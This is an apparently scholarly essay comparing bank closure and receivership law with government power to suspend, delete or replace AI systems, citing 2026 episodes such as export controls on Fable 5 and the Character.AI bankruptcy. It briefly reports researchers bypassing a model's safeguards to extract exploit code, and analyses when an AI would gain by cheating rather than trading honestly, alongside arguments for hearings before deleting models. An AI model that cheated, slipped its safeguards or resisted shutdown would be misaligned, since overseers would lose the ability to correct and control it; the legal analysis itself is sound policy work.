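The leading case on closing an institution before hearing from it began in May 1946, when federal officials put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. They accused its managers of withdrawing money without proper records, falsifying accounts, and leasing out its property on poor terms, among other things. Shareholders sued on the association's behalf, alleging that the officials acted out of malice. A special three-judge court ruled for them without a trial. It removed the conservator, struck down the law that authorized his appointment, and barred officials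 from holding the administrative hearing that the association had requested.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed all of this in *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). Justice Robert Jackson admitted that seizing an institution before hearing from it was "drastic," but accepted it because of "the impossibility of preserving credit during an investigation." An investigation can start a run, as the one at Golden Pacific later did. But Jackson left open the possibility of remedies if officials destroyed a bank's credit "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause."

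A seizure can also frighten depositors. The Long Beach shareholders later alleged in court that the conservatorship had caused large withdrawals, according to *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee*. Acting before a hearing therefore works best when officials can reopen the business under a new owner almost immediately.

From 1954, Congress required a formal hearing before regulators could appoint a conservator or receiver for a federal savings and loan association. In 1966, it again let them make these appointments without notice, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Coit Independence Joint Venture v. FSLIC* (1989).

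Courts now usually decide whether a hearing can wait by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing before stopping the payments. The Court weighed three things:

1. How much the person stands to lose.
2. How likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help.
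3. The government's interest in acting as it did, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought medical reports were fairly reliable evidence and that he could respond to them in writing. If he won later, he would also receive the payments he had missed. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

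The test usually favors closing a bank before a hearing. The owners stand to lose money, and the government needs to prevent a run. The case for closing first is weakest on the risk of a mistake, because estimates of what a bank's assets are worth can differ widely.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988) applied similar reasoning to a person. The FDIC had suspended the president of Farmers State Bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within another 60. The Court held unanimously that the FDIC could make him wait the full 90 days. It relied heavily on the grand jury, an independent body that had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. An official who shut down an AI system would need comparable assurance that the decision was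 not baseless, perhaps from an outside evaluator.

The hearing still has to come soon enough to matter. Under the original 1966 law, regulators could suspend an indicted bank officer without any hearing, before or after. A court found this unconstitutional in 1976, and Congress added a hearing two years later. In *Mallen*, the justices distinguished their earlier decision in *Barry v. Barchi*. In that case, New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The state could suspend him first, but its procedure was unconstitutional because he was likely to serve the whole suspension before anyone heard his case. Deleting a model would likewise impose the full penalty before any hearing could begin.

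In *Coit*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same concern to creditors. Coit, a real estate business, had sued a savings and loan association over $50 million in loans, and the association then failed. The receiver persuaded a court to dismiss the lawsuit and told Coit to use the receiver's claims process. Coit filed a claim for about $113 million. Six months later, the receiver said it had kept the claim for "further review," with no deadline. The Supreme Court held that Coit could go straight to court, where a judge would consider the claim afresh. The justices noted that the receiver, often the largest creditor itself, could gain from delay and might pay out the assets before Coit got a hearing. Later that year, Congress set the present 180-day limit for receivers to decide claims.

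### Whoever takes the charter accepts the rules

Jackson gave a second reason in *Fahey*. The Long Beach association had obtained a federal charter that made it subject to the law on conservators. It could not keep the charter while attacking one of its main conditions. Otherwise, Jackson wrote, the association might continue forever, whatever its managers did. Justice Wiley Rutledge agreed with the result but joined only the part of the opinion upholding the law.

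The Federal Circuit used a similar argument to reject Saratoga's claim for compensation. By accepting deposit insurance, Saratoga had given the government the right to take it over when the law's conditions were met. It therefore never had a full right to keep the government out and could not demand payment for losing one. The same court went further in *Branch v. United States*, holding that the government's seizure of one bank's assets to cover losses from the failure of another bank with the same parent was also not a taking.

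This reason would be harder to use against an AI company that started before any such law covered it. The Federal Circuit contrasted Saratoga with a coal company whose mine the government had seized to deal with a strike. The government had to compensate the coal company because the seizure order came after the company had gone into business. An AI company seized under a new emergency law would look more like the coal company. A licensing law passed well in advance would put the government in a stronger position.

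Model weights raise a further difficulty because companies usually protect them as trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing a company's trade secrets can be a taking of its property, but that Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted knowing the government might disclose it. In *Golden Pacific*, the Federal Circuit distinguished the bank from Monsanto because the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and a bank has no right to exclude its regulator.

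A license might not be enough to establish consent either. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that by choosing to sell raisins, growers had accepted a rule that made them hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in exchange for giving up constitutional rights. Deposit insurance is a real benefit, and banks can hardly operate without it. If a law offered AI companies only permission to keep selling their product, the government would have a weaker argument that they had consented to its terms.

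### Have newer rulings weakened the position?

Nobody knows how courts would treat Title II of Dodd-Frank, which gives a financial company up to 24 hours in court before its receivership. In *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*, eleven states argued that Title II was unconstitutional, partly because it could treat them worse than other creditors. An appeals court dismissed this part of the case in 2015 because no company had gone through Title II, so the states had not yet suffered the harm they feared. The first test may therefore come from a company that is already in receivership, when no court can suspend the process.

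Two Supreme Court decisions of June 2024 reduced the power of federal agencies generally. In one of them, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency. This could help a bank that disputed the meaning of an "unsafe or unsound condition." It would help much less if the bank disputed the facts, because Congress expressly left the decision to appoint a receiver to the Comptroller's discretion, and *Loper Bright* allows Congress to do that.

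In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury if the government seeks to fine them. The decision threatens the fines regulators impose on banks more than it threatens receivership, which transfers control of a bank rather than fining it. A closure that officials used purely as punishment would be more vulnerable.

Neither decision overruled *Fahey* or *Mallen*. In *Harrington v. FDIC*, decided two weeks after *Loper Bright*, a federal court in California restated the D.C. Circuit rule on injunctions. The law on banks therefore looks secure, mostly because it rests on long practice and detailed federal statutes. A new agency for AI would at first lack both the practice and the statutes.

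### If the AI were itself a legal person

American law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing them as such. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI could get much the same powers as a legal person through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary type of business. Someone would set up an LLC, write an agreement that it will do whatever the software decides, and then leave the company. The software would then control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, disputes that the law on LLCs allows this.

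Lynn LoPucki took Bayern's idea seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He argued that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. They could also easily move to another state or country, and governments that compete to register companies would have little reason to turn them away. If he is right, closing one of these companies would accomplish little, since the software could keep operating through another.

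Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take a more favorable view of legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They worry that humans and advanced AI systems with different goals would each have reason to disable the other first. They propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that both sides would gain more from trade than from conflict. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on AI systems having feelings.

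Legal rights for an AI system would not necessarily include a hearing before closure. Banks own property, make contracts, sue, and have a right to due process, yet regulators can close them without notice. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Joel Leibo and colleagues, 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up for practical purposes. On that view, a legislature could give an AI system the right to sue over its closure but not the right to delay it.

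But Salib and Goldstein's argument would be weaker if officials could close an AI system whenever they liked. Suppose a system gains $10 million a year from honest trade and could gain $60 million once by cheating everyone. If it has a 10 percent chance of being closed each year, it can expect about ten years of trade, worth $100 million, so it gains more by staying honest. If the chance is 25 percent, it can expect four years, worth $40 million, so it gains more by cheating. Clear grounds for closure would help, because a system could then reduce its risk by behaving well. A later hearing would also help if it could reverse a mistaken closure.

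The charter argument also fits an AI system badly. A bank's founders can read the conditions before they apply for a charter, but a model makes no such choice before it is trained. A law could require the model to accept a shutdown procedure in return for property rights, but its agreement would be poor evidence that the terms were fair if its developer had trained it to accept almost anything. The argument works better for an LLC that an AI controls, because a person chose to set up the company under existing law.

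### Keeping the weights until a court has ruled

The bank cases depend on a bank having no welfare of its own. A wrongful closure harms the bank's owners, staff and customers, and money can make up for much of what they lose. Golden Pacific's owners received no money, but Congress could pass a law to compensate owners for mistaken closures.

If an AI system had experiences or interests that mattered morally, money could not put right a wrongful deletion, because the system would no longer exist to receive it and might have had no owner to compensate instead. Whether any AI system has such interests is disputed. Under the *Mathews* test, though, even a modest chance that one does would increase what the system stood to lose, and so strengthen the case for a hearing before deletion.

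The government also has much less reason to delete an AI system before a hearing than to suspend it. Officials might need to stop a dangerous system at once because it could do harm during a hearing. Once they have stopped it and secured every copy they can find, waiting for a hearing no longer creates that danger. An AI service would lose customers during a suspension, as a failed bank does, but its weights would not deteriorate in storage.

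A law could therefore let officials suspend a system without a hearing, but require them to preserve the weights until a court had ruled. A judge who found the suspension unjustified could order them to switch the system back on. The weights alone might not be enough for that, so officials would also need to keep the software that runs the model and any records or memories it had built up while working, which may be stored separately. Otherwise the court could restore the trained model but not the particular system officials had suspended.

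The main objection is that stored weights can be stolen. If officials believed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they would have a serious reason to destroy it. They could reduce the risk of theft by keeping a few encrypted copies offline, and the court could hear the most dangerous cases first. Deletion before a hearing would be easiest to defend if no secure storage was available and the possible harm was enormous.

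A suspension also needs a deadline, since an indefinite one would amount to deletion. *Mallen* suggests that about 90 days could be acceptable if an independent body had already found good grounds for the decision. A review with no time limit would be unacceptable, as *Coit* suggests.

In November 2025, Anthropic voluntarily committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, with few exceptions, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed. The commitment covers models that Anthropic itself retires, and it would be least dependable if the company failed. A receiver with a bank receiver's powers can abandon burdensome contracts. A voluntary policy would bind it even less, so only a law could reliably make it keep the weights.

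## Who can order an AI system out of service today?

No American or European official can put a receiver in charge of an entire AI company in an evening, as the Comptroller can with a national bank. But several authorities can force an AI system out of use, and in 2026 the US government did so twice, once with a newly released model and once across its own agencies. The table compares their powers with the power to close a bank.

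| Power | Who decides | How fast | Chance to object first | Who keeps users served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver for a national bank | The Comptroller | One evening | None | The FDIC |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | No fixed time | Normally at least 10 working days | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, AI products | National authorities | At most 15 working days to comply | Normally at least 10 working days | Nobody |
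| EU data protection law | National data protection authorities | Immediately, if urgent | None, if urgent | Nobody |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Immediately | None | Nobody |
| US supply chain laws | The Defense Secretary, for defense purchases | Immediately, in the 2026 case | None in the 2026 case; courts disagree about its legality | The supplier, for up to six months, and only for the Pentagon |

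### What European officials can order

The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. The European Commission supervises the models. Under Article 93, it can ask a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores the request can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it proposed in November 2025 to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, did not change this date.

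National authorities deal with most AI products. If a product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules, the authorities can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, they can provisionally ban the product in their own country. Other EU governments and the Commission then have three months to object.

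In both cases, officials must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. They can skip this step in an emergency, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what they did. The American rule for banks is similar, except that the hearing normally comes after officials act.

A recall under the Act can include disabling a system that customers already use. It does not require the company to delete the model weights, so in this report's terms it stops a system without ending it. The Act has no provision for finding the customers a replacement.

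Data protection law is older and can work faster. It lets a national authority ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and a chatbot can hardly operate without processing what people type into it. On March 30, 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and gave it 20 days to explain how it would fix the problems. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it on April 28, after making changes that included clearer privacy information and an age check.

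The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block to measure how much people depended on ChatGPT. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries, assuming that output would otherwise have moved in the same way. Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. Italians also increased their use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so the recovery doesn't show that they had learned to work without ChatGPT.

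The economists' later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), casts doubt on the 50 percent figure. Using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, the economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and few companies had built anything important on it, so neither paper is much of a guide to what a sudden block would do now.

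### The export controls on Fable 5

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. that Friday the company received a US government order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Late that evening it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models kept running.

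The shutdown had the timing of a bank closing, but no buyer was ready to take over on Monday. It also went much further than the order, which did not cover American users. Something similar had happened in Italy, where the authority restricted the use of data and OpenAI responded by blocking the country. If an official orders an AI company to stop serving some people, or to stop doing one thing, the whole service may stop because the company can't shut off only that part.

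The government's letter did not explain its reasons in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that result. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. Both accounts could be true, since officials might shut down a model over a small flaw if they no longer trusted the company to fix a serious one.

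Mythos came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. On June 26 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government presumably accepted this more easily because it could know who those partners were. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable's users got it back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing. Lutnick lifted the export license requirement in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), but he reserved the right to restore it if Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Fortune,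 he said publicly that the government had made sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer standard than any of the thirteen grounds for closing a bank.

The legal basis was weak. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip physically leaves the country, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a foreigner who types a question into Fable receives only an answer and never sees the weights or source code. Under Commerce's own earlier guidance, merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it.

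Commerce could reply that people can copy much of what a model does by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds that ordinary software already raises this problem. A skilled person can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States does not cover that version. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter itself covered foreigners from every country.

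A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Doubts about the law had not slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed before arguing. A large AI company will probably do the same whenever a government it depends on gives the order.

The episode is only modest evidence of how users would cope with losing a model. Fable had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to rely on it, and its users could go back to the older Claude models they had used the week before.

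### The order to stop using Claude

The government's other order of 2026 concerned Claude, which American defense and intelligence agencies had relied on since 2024. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses," but the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

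Hegseth added that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, to allow a "seamless transition" to another supplier. Trump threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. This was the only one of these orders to provide for continuity, and only for one customer. On March 5 the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Most other agencies did not wait. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on their internal messages to describe how they responded. The government's central purchasing agency and its personnel office cut off access the same day. The Treasury removed the models by the end of the following week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. The Department of Health and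 Human Services announced it would disable Claude, and told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

A bank's receiver does that work before the closing. The President's order, read generously, gave the agencies six months for the phase-out, but they took hours or days, perhaps partly because officials feared looking slow to obey more than they feared disruption. An official phase-out period is of little use unless someone also tells users not to leave early.

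The effects spread beyond the government. One company that used Claude to serve the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders on March 26 and ruled against the government on August 27, the day the six months would have run out. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also applied the *Mathews* test and held that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A real emergency could have justified hearing from the company afterward, but the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

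Her reasoning about the risk of a mistake matters for any shutdown procedure. The Pentagon's four-page risk memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A short written exchange beforehand would have corrected the mistake.

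If a customer runs its own copy of a model, the developer may be unable to withdraw it, even if ordered to. Officials would then have to order the customer to stop as well.

The ruling left agencies free to drop Claude by lawful means. One of them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, is also exempt from Lin's injunction when it acts as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It is exempt because a law much like section 1821(j) protects a conservator from court orders, and Anthropic did not contest the point.

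Hegseth had also acted under a second law, and the government won that case when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design," according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and keep it out of defense work. The second law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, according to Lawfare, but this designation took effect at once.

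In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Courts strike much the same balance when a bank's owners try to get their bank back. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

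### Deletion orders and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, of misleading customers about its use of facial recognition. To settle the case, the company agreed to delete the models it had built with customers' photos. This is the closest any American agency has come to destroying an AI system, but the company consented, and the models were small and few people would have missed them.

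The best-known state laws give officials no comparable power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank in a weekend and has staff who know how to take over a company. The office will have no legal power to take over an AI developer.

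### Three proposals for a permanent authority

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, evaluate the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such an evaluation is only as useful as the office's staff and equipment allow. OpenAI also wanted companies to evaluate "severe risk," a term it did not define, and stated liability for serious harm only as a general principle.

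Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Two days after that, the government in effect reversed the release of Fable 5 without the proposed tests. Anthropic replied that it still thought officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

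OpenAI's approach would prevent a slow or politically motivated evaluator from holding up a harmless model, but it leaves open what happens when a model does badly. The June controls suggest that officials who think a model is dangerous will use some other law, even one that fits poorly. Developers may be better off if officials have an explicit power with set grounds and deadlines. Reversing a release also differs from blocking one, because a released model already has users who may need it.

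A third idea is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mark Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the structure in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for something similar before the end of the year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing, according to Claims Journal. One reason for the interest was that AI companies disliked ad hoc regulation. OpenAI, too, had made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it.

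Those plans included little about enforcement, which *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) tries to address. The industry body would examine developers throughout a model's life and impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing. Only the government agency supervising the body could suspend a model already in use. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle, and could then appeal to the body's board, the supervising agency and a federal court. Funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, somewhat as banks' premiums pay for deposit insurance.

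The industry might run the body for its own benefit. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public seats against 10 for the industry, and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. These safeguards address weak rules fairly well but do less to ensure speed, because a procedure with a settlement stage and three appeals suits a dispute about testing standards better than an emergency. The supervising agency would need a separate power to suspend a model immediately, with appeals afterwards.

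Thomas thinks a full version requires an act of Congress. In July the President had not yet reviewed Bessent's plan, and none of the three proposals appears to have become law by early December.

### Nobody to run the service

The existing authorities can order a company to stop, and the proposed ones could do little more. None of them could replace an AI company's managers and keep its service going, as the FDIC does with a failed bank through a bridge bank.

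The nearest thing in American law may be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defense needs. In a meeting on February 24, Hegseth threatened both to use the act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions and to ban the company as a risk. The act could keep a service running for the government. But it would leave the existing managers in charge, which would not help if they were the problem, and it was not written to protect hospitals or small businesses that use the same model.

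This gap makes the power to stop a system harder to use. An official whose only option is to switch off a widely used AI system has to weigh the danger of leaving it running against the harm to everyone who relies on it, and may well hesitate too long.

An ordinary bankruptcy court could appoint a trustee to run an AI company, but generally only after the company got into financial trouble. A profitable company with a dangerous model would not qualify, whereas the Comptroller can put even a solvent bank into receivership.

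## What would a living will for an AI system contain?

Nobody seems to have published a complete living will for an AI system. The closest proposals deal with stopping a dangerous system but mostly leave out how its users would find another provider. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, suggests "disaster resilience plans." Governments, companies and outside experts would write the plans together, and a government agency would hold them. Each plan would set out what officials could do in an emergency and where they could contain the damage.

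In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) offers a more detailed version for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. One company may run the model while another runs the program that directs it, so neither can stop the whole agent alone. Perez therefore wants an interruption plan, settled before the agent goes into use, that binds every company needed to stop it. He would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to triage patients or authorize payments.

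Existing law contains only fragments of such a plan. Perez surveyed forty laws, company policies and other instruments and found seven with binding requirements about stopping. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may restart. Chinese rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require providers to set security requirements in advance for ending a service and to notify users before it ends. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced the same month, would require developers to preserve a stopped model's weights. It would also have the Department of Homeland Security consider requiring developers to be able to move users to a backup system or an earlier version.

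A plan could cover a company or a single model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favors regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating models or their uses. This approach suits the parts of a plan that deal with staff, money and computers. But a healthy company can have one dangerous model, so the plan would also need separate instructions for each important model.

### Which services have to continue

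A bank knows who its depositors are and roughly what they would lose if it closed, but an AI provider may not know what its customers use its model for. One might use it to write advertisements and another to sort emergency calls, and the provider may be unable to tell them apart, especially if both buy access through another company. The list of critical functions would therefore have to come largely from the customers.

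Banks already make lists like this for their own suppliers. British regulators require them to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and map what each depends on. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. British regulators expect similar exit plans for important outsourcing.

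These rules apply to AI, but in *The AI Resilience Gap*, the Oxford computer scientist Jonathan Shelby (2026) suspects that many firms leave AI out of their plans. The staff who check whether a model is fair and accurate are usually not the ones who prepare for outages, and the two groups rarely share records. Shelby proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how much an important service relies on them, and by whether the firm could switch to another model, fall back on a simpler method, or do neither.

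One of his examples is a bank that answers customers' questions with a chatbot. It can fall back on its call center only while it keeps enough trained people there. Another bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model and scraps the rules, so it has no fallback, even if the bank has promised "human oversight" in writing.

Individual plans can also fail together. If thirty hospitals all name the same provider as their backup, each plan may look sound on its own, but the provider may be unable to serve all thirty at once. Only an authority that sees all the plans can spot this. In British finance, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and Shelby reports that large AI providers are expected to be among them. An AI living will would need someone to designate critical suppliers to hospitals and public offices in the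 same way.

Outside finance, the best-known American guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asks organizations to have procedures for phasing out AI systems safely and working mechanisms for deactivating them. An organization could follow both recommendations without having an alternative service for its users to move to.

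### Where the users would go

Suppose a provider carries 100 units of traffic, of which 15 are critical, and its rivals have enough spare computers to handle 40. If the provider goes offline, a good plan moves the 15 critical units first and then 25 others. The remaining 60 lose service.

Without a plan, 60 units still go dark, but the rivals' space goes to whichever customers switch fastest. If critical users are no faster than anyone else, they get 15 percent of the 40 units:

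0.15 × 40 = 6

Nine critical units then stop running while rivals run 34 units that could have waited. In this case, a list of critical functions would keep those nine units running without adding any computers.

If the company is bankrupt but its model is safe, users don't have to switch to another system. A buyer or temporary manager can keep running the same model on the same computers, much as a bridge bank keeps a failed bank's branches open.

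If the model itself is dangerous, no buyer may run it, and only the rivals' 40 units are available at first. The computers are still harmless, so a rival could install its own model on them. If it restored 12 units a day, the remaining 60 would be back in five days. The plan should therefore let officials transfer the computers, with their leases and power supply, separately from the weights. The provider might also fall back on an older model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, provided that model does not have the same flaw.

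Rivals' models may have the same flaw. If half of their spare capacity runs on such models, only 20 units are usable.

| Situation | Critical units dark | Other units dark |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keeps a safe model running | 0 | 0 |
| Model stops, critical users move first | 0 | 60 |
| Model stops, no plan | 9 | 51 |
| Model stops, critical users move first, half of rivals' capacity unusable | 0 | 80 |

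The table counts every unit that moves as a success, which is too optimistic. A substitute model may answer promptly but be wrong more often, and Shelby warns that ordinary monitoring would show such a service as healthy. If one in five critical tasks fails on the new model, 3 of the 15 units are in effect lost, even though nothing is offline. Customers would need to test their substitute before depending on it.

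### What happened to Character.AI

Character.AI, which ran a popular service on which people talked to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell its assets, and Disney was ready to bid $20 million, according to *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026). The company had faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm. Disney wanted a license to some of its technology, not the app. The company warned that the app would shut down completely if nobody bought it, according to *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

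The most sensitive asset in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale was its users' conversations. The company had more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The states also wanted any buyer to accept nine conditions, but the company's draft sale contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

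On November 14, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed one day earlier. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected on November 23. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives their reasons. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or delete chats when users asked, and could pass the data to a new owner without telling anyone. The company had also given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court. The attorneys general asked the judge to reject the bidder and keep children's chats out of any sale.

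The judge let the bid open the auction on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. It is to receive the brand, the app and the AI models, and Disney gets its license. Adult users' accounts, characters and chats move with the platform, but accounts of users under 18 do not, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). There is a backup bidder in case the sale fails. The court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sales around December 31.

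If the court approves, an ordinary bankruptcy will have kept a large AI service running and more than doubled the cash on offer, a better result than the company's warning suggested. But finding the buyer took seven weeks, longer than a hospital could wait, and the exclusion of children's accounts became public only after the states objected. A living will could have settled in advance which data a buyer could never receive, and given adults time to delete their chats before a transfer.

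### Weights, staff and money

Character.AI's characters, and users' years of conversation with them, were probably scarcer than its model weights, because users could not get them from another chatbot. By 2025 the company had stopped developing its own models and relied on open ones from DeepSeek, Meta and others, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

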